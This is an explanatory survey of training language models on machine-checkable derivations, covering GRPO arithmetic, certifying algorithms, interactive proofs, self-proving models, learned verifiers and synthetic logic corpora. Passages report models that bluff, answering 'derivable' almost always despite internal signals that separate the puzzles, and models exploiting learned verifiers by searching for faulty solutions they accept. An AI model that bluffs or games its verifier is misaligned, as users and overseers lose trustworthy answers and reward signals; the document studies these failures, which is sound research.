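# Training language models on machine-checkable derivations: what it does for accuracy and honesty

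## Checkable derivations and how models are trained on them

A derivation is a series of steps leading to an answer, where each step is claimed to follow from stated premises or earlier steps. Logic proofs and worked arithmetic solutions are both derivations. A derivation is machine-checkable when a simple program can check every step against explicit rules, without judging whether the text sounds plausible. Developers of large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) now train heavily on problems whose solutions can be checked this way, because a program can grade millions of attempts at little expense. It is less clear whether this training makes a model more truthful in general or only better at problems a program can grade.

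### A small rule problem

Suppose p1 and p2 are facts, and two rules hold: p3 follows from p1 and p2 together, and p4 follows from p3. Then p4 follows, and the proof takes four lines.

```
p1   fact
p2   fact
p3   from p1, p2
p4   from p3
```

A checker is a fixed program that accepts or rejects an answer, a step or a whole proof by explicit rules. It does not have to be able to find proofs. In this example, it goes through the lines in order and confirms that each statement is either a given fact or the conclusion of a rule whose conditions all appear on earlier lines. It then confirms that the last line is p4.

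Now change one rule, so that p4 needs p6 instead of p3. Nothing yields p6, so p4 no longer follows. A failed search for a proof would be weak evidence of that, since the search may have missed a route. A complete list of what does follow is much better:

```
p1   fact
p2   fact
p3   from p1, p2
```

The checker tests that this list contains the facts, that it omits p4, and that whenever all of a rule's conditions are on the list, the rule's conclusion is too. The rule for p4 needs p6, which is not on the list, so that rule never applies. Every derivation starts from the facts and proceeds by the rules, so it can reach only statements on the list, and p4 is not among them. The list is therefore as conclusive a proof of "not derivable" as the four-line proof was of "derivable".

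This pair is shortened from an example in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), which trained models on puzzles with 20 statements each. Every underivable puzzle in the paper is a derivable one with a single swap of this sort. The two versions have the same facts, number of rules and length, so a model cannot tell them apart by size.

Both the proof and the list are certificates, extra output that lets a simple program confirm an answer without redoing the work. Computer scientists have a formal theory of what certificates can guarantee. For many practical questions, only one of the two possible answers has a certificate. For example, a single failing input proves that a computer program is wrong, but the program could pass any number of tests and still have a bug. Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded the two verdicts on their puzzles unequally to imitate this situation.

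### Imitating checked derivations

The older way to train on checkable derivations is supervised training. Each example pairs a problem with a derivation, and training adjusts the model's weights to make each token (a word or piece of a word) of the derivation more probable given the text before it. The checker runs on the data before training.

*Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) describes a careful way to generate logic problems with checkable labels. A generator writes an unlimited number of problems, and a solver determines each label. Code that shares nothing with the generator then checks a certificate for every problem. When the premises don't settle the question either way, the label is "neutral" and the certificate consists of small concrete situations that fit the premises.

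A checked derivation shows that an answer is right, but a solver may not have needed those steps to reach it. Juran and colleagues give the example of a chain of five if-then rules leading from a fact to a goal. A solver who may also merge neighbouring rules before applying them has 42 minimal proofs to choose from, and no single step appears in all of them. They audited existing datasets and found that problems labelled as five steps deep in FLD×2, a synthetic logic corpus, have on average only about two steps that every proof must include. In ProofWriter, an older corpus, the average at the same depth is 4.7. These counts depend on which rules a solver may use, and allowing extra rules can lower them but never raise them. A model described as "trained on deep, verified proofs" may therefore have practised mostly shallow ones.

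### Paying for answers that pass

In reinforcement learning, the model writes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. When the scorer is a program, this is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for open models, introduced the name for its last training stage, which came after supervised training and training on preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that RLVR uses task-specific checkers, code executors or other tools for the scoring that people or learned reward models used to do. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't.

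Most RLVR work uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the de facto standard. The idea fits in a few lines of arithmetic. Take one problem and sample 8 answers from the model. Say 2 are right. Then:

- the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 2/8 = 0.25;
- each right answer gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75;
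- each wrong answer gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

These numbers are called advantages. The update makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size. If 6 of the 8 answers had been right, each right answer would have an advantage of only +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. The group mean is a running estimate of how hard the problem is for this model, so the developer doesn't have to train a second large model to make that estimate.

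The original version in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is about 0.43 here, so the two advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. Many people have dropped the division because, as Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard deviation is small on very easy or very hard problems, and dividing by it makes the update much larger. With 1 right answer in 8, the right one gets an advantage of +0.88 without the division and about +2.65 with it. Bottman and Oblomkov use the undivided form, and by their analysis this choice changes which of two competing behaviours a given reward favours.

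If all 8 answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) avoid this by inserting a known correct derivation into every group. They prove that this adds an imitation term to the GRPO update, so the method combines imitation with reinforcement learning. Another common hybrid samples many solutions, keeps those with the right final answer, and runs ordinary supervised training on them.

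### What the reward looks at

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a step reward depends on whether individual steps are valid. For example, the reply "p3 follows from p1; p4 follows from p3; so p4 is derivable" to the first version of the rule problem reaches the right verdict, but its first step is invalid because the rule for p3 also needs p2. Under an outcome reward, the reply scores 1, and GRPO makes the whole text more probable, including the invalid step. A step reward would give that step a lower score.

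*DeepSeekMath* presents a version of GRPO that scores each step, normalizes the scores across the group, and gives each token the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. A bad step therefore lowers the total for its own tokens and those of earlier steps, but not for sound steps that come later.

A fixed program usually can't score the steps of a solution written in ordinary language. The alternative is a learned verifier, a trained model that judges whether an answer or a step is right and that can itself be wrong. Bista (2026) warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that a learned verifier may reward steps that merely look plausible, which teaches the model being trained to sound correct. Outcome rewards are far simpler to set up. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning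 model, was trained with only outcome rewards and a reward for correct formatting. The reward did not assess the trace, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer.

### Four measures of truth-tracking

"Truth-tracking" here means answering correctly, for valid reasons, and without claiming more than the evidence supports. Experiments measure these properties separately, and most confusion about the subject comes from reporting a measurement of one as evidence of another.

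| Measure | What researchers count | A failure on the rule problem |
|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | Share of problems with the right final answer | Saying "derivable" after the rule change |
| Trace validity | Share of traces in which every step passes a checker, whatever the final answer | Deriving p3 from p1 alone |
| Calibration with abstention | Match between stated confidence and actual success; declining to answer when the evidence runs out | Being 99% sure on every puzzle and wrong on a third of them |
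| Honesty | Whether the model asserts only what its own evidence supports | Claiming to have a proof of p4 when it has none |

The best documented split between accuracy and validity is a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. The model trained only on final answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, and the model trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. But among solutions with correct answers, human raters found a faulty step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. The raters disagreed a lot, so the last two figures are rough.

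Puduppully and colleagues used a program instead of human raters to check the traces. They trained small models (124 million parameters) on synthetic word problems for which the program can identify exactly which quantities each step should use. All the training traces were valid. On problems of the length seen in training, right answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together. On the hardest test problems, which had 23 operations against at most 15 in training, the model answered 58% correctly, but 31.6% of those correct answers had an invalid trace. Only about 40% of all replies were therefore both right and valid. Luck explains some of the gap, since in this arithmetic a model that always answered "0" would score about 15%. But over half of the invalid traces passed every check on grammar and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity. A human skimming the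 text would probably miss that error.

A trace can also pass the check and still reach a wrong answer. The program in that study does not check which operation combines two quantities, so it can accept a trace that multiplies where it should add. If a checker covers everything, a valid trace that ends in the stated answer guarantees that the answer is correct.

The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. A perfect score is zero. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about short passages, some with the needed passages removed. Ordinary RLVR reached 63.0% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.37. Adding a reward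 term that scores the stated confidence gave 62.1% accuracy and an error of 0.03. The first model also got 37% of the questions wrong, so its calibration error is what you'd expect if its stated confidence were always near 100%. However, that model had no training in stating its confidence. Its reward also didn't discourage guessing, since a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0.

A model can be well calibrated without being useful. If half the puzzles in a set are derivable, a model that always says "derivable, 50% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't show which puzzles are derivable. Similarly, a model that always abstains never overclaims, but it solves nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore test answerable and unanswerable problems together.

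Honesty is the hardest of the four to define, and the literature uses the word in at least two ways. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines honesty as agreement between what a model says and what it believes, and accuracy as agreement between its beliefs and the facts, so a model can be honest but mistaken. Liu and colleagues call a model honest if it answers when the premises entail a conclusion and abstains otherwise. By that standard, a model that overlooks the missing p6 is dishonest, though "wrong" seems the better word. Distinguishing dishonesty from error requires evidence of what information the model has, beyond what it says. Bottman and Oblomkov found such evidence in models that had come to answer "derivable" on nearly everything. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations could still largely separate the derivable puzzles from the underivable ones. That looks more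 like bluffing, which is making a claim one cannot support because doing so is rewarded, than like ignorance.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The modest claim is that training with machine checking raises accuracy. Almost any practice on logic puzzles will improve scores on logic puzzles, so a test of this claim must compare the model with one that had the same amount of practice on similar material without the checking.

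The claim that checked training makes the reasoning valid is stronger, and accuracy figures can't settle it, for the reasons above. Testing it requires running a checker on the model's own traces, preferably for problems longer or more unusual than those in training, because that is where Puduppully and colleagues found mismatches between answers and traces.

The most ambitious claim is that the benefits extend to questions that can't be checked mechanically, such as why a company failed or whether a historical account is fair. Much of the interest in the subject depends on this claim because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, RLVR applies only where a program can objectively verify the output. A model that has practised noticing that p6 is missing might also notice when an argument about a company lacks a premise. But a habit of guessing could transfer just as well,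 and a model gets plenty of practice at guessing when an outcome reward gives no credit for "I don't know".

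## What theory guarantees about answers that carry a certificate

Accuracy is an average over many questions. If a model gets 90% of algebra problems right, a user still can't tell whether a particular answer is one of the wrong ones. A certificate can establish whether that answer is correct. Computer scientists worked out what certificates guarantee long before anyone trained a language model to write them, and most of that theory applies to models unchanged because it doesn't depend on how an answer was produced.

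### Programs that justify their output

In 1993 a researcher sent Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher a graph (points and the edges between them) and a drawing of it with no crossing edges. Their software library, LEDA, had classified this graph as impossible to draw without crossings. The algorithm was well known and its proof was sound, but the implementation had a bug, which took them some days to find.

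In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) trace a design rule to this episode: a program should return evidence for its answer that the user can easily check. If a graph can be drawn without crossings, the later version of the program returns the order of the edges around each point, and a checker confirms it by counting points, edges and regions. If not, the program returns a copy within the graph of one of two small patterns that cannot be drawn without crossings.

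In general, a certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an output y together with a certificate w. A witness predicate W(x, y, w) is a true-or-false test on the three together. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, write the main requirement as an implication:

```
φ(x) and W(x, y, w)  →  ψ(x, y)
```

Here φ is what the program may assume about its input, and ψ is the specification, the formal statement that y is a correct output for x. So if the input satisfies φ and the test passes, the output is correct.

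McConnell and colleagues also require checkability and simplicity. Checkability means that a program can easily evaluate W. Simplicity means that the implication has a short proof, so a user can see why passing the test settles the question. Förster, Klesen and colleagues (2024) note in a paper on visual proofs that simplicity is deliberately subjective, because it depends on what counts as common knowledge.

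To trust a certificate, the user only has to understand why a graph containing one of the two patterns has no crossing-free drawing, which takes a few lines of arithmetic to show. The converse, that every graph without a crossing-free drawing contains one of the patterns, is a famous theorem. It guarantees that a certificate always exists, but the user doesn't need to know its proof.

The approach is general in principle. McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, and they prove that every deterministic program has, in a weak sense, a certifying version about as fast as the original. But the construction is artificial and needs a formal proof that the original program is correct. They think finding a natural certificate for a new problem is still something of an art.

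### A worked certificate

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of 252 and 198 is 18. Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeated division:

```
252 = 1·198 + 54
198 = 3·54  + 36
 54 = 1·36  + 18
 36 = 2·18  + 0
```

The last nonzero remainder, 18, is the answer. Working back up through the lines gives 18 = 54 − 36 = 4·54 − 198 = 4·252 − 5·198. The certificate is the pair of coefficients, 4 and −5.

The checker first confirms that 18 divides both 252 and 198 (252 = 14·18 and 198 = 11·18). Then it confirms that 4·252 − 5·198 = 1008 − 990 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4·252 and 5·198, and therefore their difference, 18. So no common divisor is larger than 18.

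Each test catches a different kind of wrong answer. A claimed GCD of 6 passes the division test, but no integer coefficients give 6, because every integer combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. A claimed GCD of 36 passes the coefficient test, since 8·252 − 10·198 = 36, but 36 doesn't divide 198.

Acceptance guarantees the answer only for this pair of numbers. The program that found the 18 might fail on the next pair, and the checker would then reject its output. Rejection is less informative, because a correct answer can come with a wrong certificate. If the solver returns 18 with the coefficients 4 and −4, for example, the checker rejects the output even though 18 is correct.

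### What the user still has to trust

The trusted base is everything that has to work for acceptance to imply correctness. It includes the checker, the proof that W implies a correct output, the specification, and the compiler and hardware used to run the checker. The solver is not part of it. The de Bruijn criterion, a standard rule for computer-generated proofs, requires that a small independent program be able to verify them.

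Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2015), in *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks*, show what checking a large proof takes. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap operations that puts any n numbers in order. In earlier work, they had established that sorting 9 numbers requires 25 such operations. The search took more than ten years of processor time, or about a month on a cluster. The program logged nearly 70 million successful shortcuts in 27 gigabytes, and a separate checker replayed the log in just over six hours.

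The checker itself could contain errors, so the researchers proved the underlying theory in Coq, a program for writing formal proofs, and automatically extracted a new checker from that proof. The extracted checker treats the log as untrusted advice and ignores any entry that turns out to be wrong. By 2015 it had confirmed the results for up to 8 inputs. Writing the formal proof also exposed minor gaps in the researchers' earlier handwritten proofs.

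Mehlhorn used to answer sceptics by saying that checkers are simple enough for people to assume they are right. Alkassar and colleagues, including Mehlhorn, tested that assumption by formally verifying checkers for three LEDA problems. One problem is to find the largest set of edges in a graph such that no two edges share an endpoint. The published account of the solver takes 15 pages and the checker only one, but the checker still had a bug. It never tested whether the proposed edges belonged to the graph, so it could have accepted an answer containing edges that weren't there.

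Formal verification removes that sort of mistake. The user still relies on the verification tools and on the specification, which may precisely state the wrong thing. Audits of checkers have since found this problem in practice.

### Why one verdict can be much harder to certify

One can show that 25 operations are enough to sort 9 numbers by running a network with 25 operations on the 512 possible sequences of nine 0s and 1s. By a standard theorem, a network that sorts all of those sorts any input. Showing that 24 operations are not enough requires ruling out about 2 × 10³⁷ candidate networks, which is why the log takes up 27 gigabytes.

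The same imbalance appears in the satisfiability problem (SAT), which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes every clause of a formula true. An assignment that works is its own certificate, since a checker can substitute the values and look. For a million variables it takes up a million bits, about an eighth of a megabyte. If no assignment works, the solver has to produce a derivation. Take three clauses:

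```
A or B
A or not B
not A
```

The first two clauses together imply A, because A holds whether B is true or false. That contradicts the third clause, so no assignment satisfies all three. Modern SAT solvers write logs of this kind, in which each new clause follows from earlier ones and the last step is a contradiction. The logs can be very large. One published in 2014, for a special case of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, was about 13 gigabytes.

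Nobody knows whether a better proof system could always keep such proofs short, meaning that their length grows no faster than a fixed power of the formula's length. Most specialists expect that none can, but proving this would also settle the P versus NP problem, so it is unlikely to be easy.

Sometimes the imbalance exists only because no one has yet invented the missing certificate. A factor proves that a number isn't prime, and a less obvious certificate can prove that a number is prime. *Essentially Optimal Interactive Certificates in Linear Algebra* (Dumas and Kaltofen, 2018) describes one for a prime m, which consists of the factors of m − 1 and one suitably chosen number. A computer can check it quickly.

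Graph isomorphism, the question of whether two graphs have the same structure under different labels, is an intermediate case. A list matching the points of one graph to those of the other proves that they have the same structure. Proving that they don't needs a special proof system. *A Proof System for Graph (Non)-Isomorphism Verification* (Banković, Drecun and Marić, 2023) describes one in which a solver reduces each graph to a standard form and logs the steps, and an independent checker confirms that each form is right. If the two forms differ, the graphs have different structures.

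Certifying that software has no bugs left is also harder than certifying that it has one, because it requires a formal proof covering every possible input. McConnell and colleagues point out that certifying programs partly avoid this problem because users can test them on every run. The user learns that the current output is correct without having to know whether the program always is.

### What random questions add

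The certificates discussed so far are all fixed texts, and their checkers never accept a wrong answer. If the user tolerates a tiny chance of error, a checker can verify many more kinds of claims.

Suppose a program outputs a matrix C as the product of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices A and B. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. Rusin Freivalds's test, which Dumas and Kaltofen build on, picks a random column v of 0s and 1s and compares A(Bv) with Cv, which takes three million multiplications. If any entry of C is wrong, the test detects the error at least half the time. Running the test 20 times takes 60 million multiplications and gives a wrong C less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing every time.

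Interactive proofs also let the checker, called the verifier, ask the prover questions. They have two defining properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can get every correct claim accepted. Soundness means that no prover, however powerful, can get a false claim accepted with probability above some small number s, the soundness error.

Questioning the prover helps with verdicts that lack short certificates. For example, a famous protocol proves that two graphs are not isomorphic, meaning that they differ in structure. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the graphs differ in structure, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either one, so the prover can only guess, and the probability of twenty correct answers in a row is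 below one in a million. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson describes how repeated challenges like these can make a sceptic statistically certain.

The guarantee can depend on the order of the messages. In a protocol by Dumas and Kaltofen, the prover first commits to a polynomial g that is supposed to describe a matrix. The verifier then picks a random number λ, and the prover must supply a certified value of the true polynomial at λ, which the verifier compares with g(λ). Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points, so with a million possible values of λ, a false g passes with probability at most 1 in 10,000. A prover who knew λ beforehand could choose a false g that matches the true polynomial at λ. When no live exchange is possible, the prover can derive λ from a cryptographic hash of the matrix and g, but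 soundness then depends on nobody being able to predict or manipulate the hash.

Interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, including showing that a formula has no satisfying assignment. With two provers that can't communicate, an efficient verifier can check exponentially long computations, as *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) recounts. However, the theory allows the honest prover unlimited computing power, which a language model doesn't have.

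A related method certifies averages. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) describe how an auditor can verify a developer's claim about a model's accuracy or calibration to within a chosen margin. For a margin of one percentage point, and ignoring constant factors, an auditor working alone would have to grade about 10,000 outputs, but only about 100 with the developer as an untrusted prover. The auditor still has to collect some 10,000 fresh inputs, and Couteau et al. prove that no protocol can generally avoid this when the data come from the real world. Their protocol for graders who disagree works only if the margin is more than twice the average disagreement, which is a serious limitation for subjects where judgments vary. If the auditor's and the developer's graders differ by 3 points on average, the protocol can't certify anything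 finer than 6 points.

### Training a model to prove its answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) apply this theory to language models. They fix a sound verifier, written by people, and a distribution of questions. A model is β-Self-Proving if, with probability at least β, it answers a random question and then gets the verifier to accept that answer. Such a model is correct with probability at least β − s, because the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.

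β is an average over questions, so it can fall if the questions change, whereas soundness holds for every question and every model, including one built to deceive the verifier. Other researchers train the verifier too, in setups called prover-verifier games, and soundness is then no longer automatic.

Transcript Learning, one of two proposed training methods, is supervised training on records of successful exchanges. Each record contains the question, the correct answer, and every message the prover and verifier then sent. Training raises the probability that the model reproduces the recorded transcript exactly. The verifier accepts at least that often, because it may accept other transcripts too. For example, if the record shows that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 using the coefficients 4 and −5, the verifier would also accept 15 and −19, since 15·252 − 19·198 is also 18.

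Transcript Learning provably reaches a Self-Proving model after enough examples, and the number in the bound grows with the square of the proof's length. But the theorem assumes that the training objective is concave, which is generally not true for neural networks. It also assumes that some setting of the model's weights makes it Self-Proving.

Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF) trains a model without recorded proofs. The model writes an answer and a proof, the training code runs the verifier, and the weights change only if the verifier accepts. The model must therefore be able to prove some answers before RLVF starts, and Transcript Learning can get it that far. On average, each RLVF update points in the direction that most increases the acceptance rate, but there is no theorem showing that RLVF converges.

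Amit and colleagues describe RLVR as an implementation of RLVF. Their training updates are very similar, but RLVF's guarantee applies to RLVR only if the program checks a proof. Much RLVR compares the final answer with an answer key, which someone asking a new question doesn't have. The RLVF verifier doesn't use an answer key, so the user can run the same program after training.

Their experiment uses the GCD certificate above. They trained a very small transformer (6.3 million parameters) from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. This proof system has zero soundness error, so every accepted answer is correct. Subtracting the share of accepted answers from the share of correct answers therefore gives the share that were correct but unproved.

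| Training | Correct | Correct and proved | Correct but unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | No proofs written | 99.8% |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

Annotated transcripts made the biggest difference. They include the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm before the coefficients, like the lines of division above, but the verifier receives only the coefficients. At every cutoff on the number of steps, the models proved a larger share of answers than the share of pairs on which Euclid's algorithm finishes within that many steps, so they did more than carry out the steps they had practised.

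RLVF worked but was slow, taking four million updates and over a month on one GPU. The run started from a weaker model than the one in the table's second row. The paper reports the starting model's proof rate as 40% in one place and 48% in another.

Learning to write proofs lowered accuracy slightly, by about a dozen answers in 1,000, though the plain model had almost no room to improve. The training did add a way to tell which answers are safe to use. The method also has a practical limit, since each new kind of problem needs its own verifier and, so far, its own trained model.

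### Learning the checker from examples

Nobody has a fixed checker for reasoning in ordinary language. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) ask how many examples it takes to learn one. Their learned verifier checks a solution step by step and reports the first step that doesn't follow. The learner chooses the verifier from N candidates, and the theory assumes that one of them is perfect.

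The easiest goal is to judge solutions from the same source as the training data. The learner sees solutions labelled as correct or with their first faulty step, and picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels. A candidate with an error rate above ε survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. To make it unlikely (probability at most δ) that any bad candidate survives, it is enough to have

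```
m = (1/ε) · (ln N + ln(1/δ))
```

With ε and δ both at 1%, the bound is about 1,840 labelled solutions for a million candidates and about 3,220 for a trillion. A similar bound holds for infinite sets of candidates, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps in a solution.

However, such a verifier is unreliable once a model searches for solutions it will accept. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of faulty solutions. A model that submits 100 independent faulty attempts has a 63% chance of having at least one accepted. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and the model would change whichever step the verifier had rejected, so the new solutions might look unlike anything in the training data. The 1% rate doesn't measure how often the verifier would wrongly accept those. Reinforcement learning against a learned verifier is this kind of search on a huge scale, because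 each update favours whatever the verifier accepted.

Balcan and colleagues therefore define stronger goals, which require the verifier to reject every faulty solution to most problems, wherever the solution came from.

| What the learner sees | What the verifier must do | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random correct and faulty solutions, with the first faulty step marked | Judge new solutions from the same source, with few errors | Grows with log N |
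| Random problems, each with a small set of reference solutions | On most problems, accept the reference solutions and no faulty ones | Grows with log N |
| Random problems, each with one of many correct solutions | On most problems, accept most correct solutions and never a faulty one | Can grow with N itself |

The goal in the middle row requires a finite number of possible reasoning steps. The last row is closest to ordinary reasoning, where a problem has many good solutions but a dataset contains only one. In that setting, the learner accepts a step only if every candidate verifier that still fits the data accepts it. The perfect verifier is always among those candidates, so the combined verifier never accepts a step that the perfect one would reject. But it may need about a million examples for a million candidates, unless the set of candidates has a helpful structure. A handwritten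 checker needs no examples, and its soundness doesn't depend on which problems it is given.

### What acceptance leaves open about the model

In the GCD experiment, the model writes its answer before the certificate, and because it produces text from left to right, the certificate can't have influenced the answer. An accepted certificate proves that 18 is right but doesn't show how the model found it. The coefficients may come from a separate skill that the model uses only when the format requires them. For the same reason, soundness can't show that a model believes its proof, or that it would change its answer if the proof failed.

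Rejection is also poor evidence of error. After plain Transcript Learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of the answers, but about 97% of the rejected answers were correct. A developer can still build a trustworthy product from such a model by showing only the accepted answers. With the annotated version, users would get a correct answer to 96% of their questions and "I don't know" to the rest. The "I don't know" would come from the software around the model, because the model itself writes an answer and a supposed proof every time, including for the 1.4% of questions it gets wrong.

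Neither training method discourages this. Under RLVF, as under an ordinary outcome reward, the model gets no less reward for a false proof than for admitting it has no proof.

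## Experiments that train on machine-checked proofs and traces

The GCD experiment trained a small model from scratch on one kind of problem and tested it on the same kind. Most supervised studies instead train an existing language model on thousands of valid derivations in logic or program analysis, then test it on problems it hasn't practised. Few include the matched comparison set needed to separate the effect of checking from the effect of practice.

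### Synthetic logic corpora

*Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2023) presents a problem generator called FLD. It builds a proof tree by applying randomly chosen rules from a set of about ten, which together can derive every valid rule of first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some"). It then adds up to about 20 irrelevant facts and turns the formulas into English with random content, such as "If an earthquake occurs, then the year ends", so that general knowledge doesn't help. To make a problem whose answer is "unknown", the generator deletes some of the facts that the proof needs.

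The researchers trained T5, an older Google model, to write the proofs. After brief further training on each test corpus, the FLD-trained model gave the right verdict with a right proof on 81.3% of problems, averaged over six synthetic corpora. A model trained on RuleTaker, an older corpus with only two kinds of rule, averaged 78.5%, and one trained on neither averaged 62.6%. On EntailmentBank, whose proofs people wrote by hand, FLD's advantage over RuleTaker disappeared. On its easiest task, the FLD-trained model scored 39.2%, the RuleTaker-trained model 39.4%, and the model trained on neither 36.8%.

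After training on valid proofs, T5 also gave right verdicts more often than right proofs. On new problems from the same generator, it gave the right verdict 91.6% of the time, but both the right verdict and a right proof only 75.8% of the time. When the proofs had up to eight levels, the figures were 72.2% and 44.4%. The scoring appears to accept only the generator's own proof, so it may mark some valid proofs as wrong.

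The group's next corpus, FLD×2, has about 50 rules, a vocabulary of 100,000 words and near-miss facts, such as facts that supply only F when a rule needs both F and G. In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024), the group trained two sizes of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, on 100,000 examples from this corpus and, in separate runs, on the same number from three others, then tested the models on 31 benchmarks. The table gives average scores for the 70-billion-parameter model.

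| Benchmarks | Untrained | PARARULE-Plus | RuleTaker | FLD | FLD×2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 57.4 | 57.7 | 61.4 | 65.7 | 66.1 |
| Mathematics | 60.0 | 59.8 | 62.1 | 63.6 | 63.3 |
| Code | 46.2 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| Inference between sentences | 73.7 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 76.1 |
| Commonsense, reading and science | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.4 | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| All | 60.0 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 64.2 | 64.4 |

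FLD×2 helped most with logic, but its gains in mathematics and code are also large enough to matter. The other columns suggest that valid derivations do little by themselves. Training on 100,000 examples from PARARULE-Plus, which also consists of valid synthetic deductions, raised the overall average by 0.4 points. The variety of rules probably explains part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because RuleTaker added 2.7 points with the same two kinds of rule as PARARULE-Plus, a similarly small vocabulary and the same range of proof lengths.

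When Morishita and colleagues removed the near-miss facts, the 8-billion-parameter model's logic score fell from 52.2 to 49.9, the largest drop in that score from any change they tried. This is some evidence that practice with insufficient premises teaches a model to notice them.

All of these runs used an optimizer that penalizes the model for moving far from its original weights. Without that penalty, the trained models did worse than the untrained ones, probably because training on a corpus full of made-up facts overwrites real ones.

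### Ten thousand proofs that didn't help

That last result may explain a negative finding. In *Synthetically generated proofs in Propositional Logic and Language Model reasoning performance*, Marchiafava, Sen and Moua used an automated theorem prover to write 10,000 proofs by contradiction, turned them into English, and trained two sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen2 on them. The 7-billion-parameter model got slightly worse on every test: grade-school word problems (80.1% to 78.1%), predicting what short programs do (37.9% to 36.9%), grid puzzles (8.4% to 7.1%) and a broad knowledge exam (67.5% to 67.0%). The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost nearly half its score on word problems (43.3% to 22.4%) and improved only at predicting what programs do, by 1.4 points.

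All 10,000 proofs were valid, but the corpus was narrow. Its formulas used four letters and their negations, and it left out every case in which the conclusion didn't follow. Marchiafava and colleagues used no protection against forgetting and no comparison corpus. They also didn't report whether the models had become better at propositional proofs, so the training may simply have damaged the models. The study does show that training on a large set of valid proofs won't always improve reasoning in general.

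*FOL-TRACES* (Lee, Liaw and Yogatama, 2025) describes a corpus of 7.4 million examples, or 3.5 billion tokens. Each example simplifies a random formula step by step, with a symbolic algebra program confirming the steps. A language model then replaces the symbols with predicates such as "Sunny(x)". In the only training run, a sanity check, a 125-million-parameter model learned to say whether a formula is true or false. It got 76% right on the simplest unseen formulas and 92% on the most complex. Doing better on the complex formulas is odd and may come from some surface cue. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether the training helps with anything else.

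### Steps that every proof must contain

A valid proof can contain steps that the problem doesn't require. A step is one application of a rule to particular premises, and Juran and colleagues call it mandatory if it occurs in every proof of the goal. To test whether a step is mandatory, a program tries to derive the goal without it.

In the first rule problem, where p3 follows from p1 and p2, and p4 follows from p3, both steps are mandatory. If we add a rule that p4 follows from p1, the goal has two proofs with no step in common, so no step is mandatory. A problem without mandatory steps can still be hard. If it has two separate ten-step proofs, the solver still has to find all ten steps of one of them.

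FLD×2 problems labelled as five deep have about two mandatory steps, and their shortest proofs average about three steps. Across all depths, 40% of FLD×2 problems have no mandatory step, either because the conclusion is already among the premises or because the same premises can be combined in several orders. ProofWriter's depth labels are much more accurate, but in its test set, 96% of the contradicted conclusions contain a negation, compared with 7% of those that follow from the premises. A program that checks only whether the conclusion contains a negation scores 94.5%.

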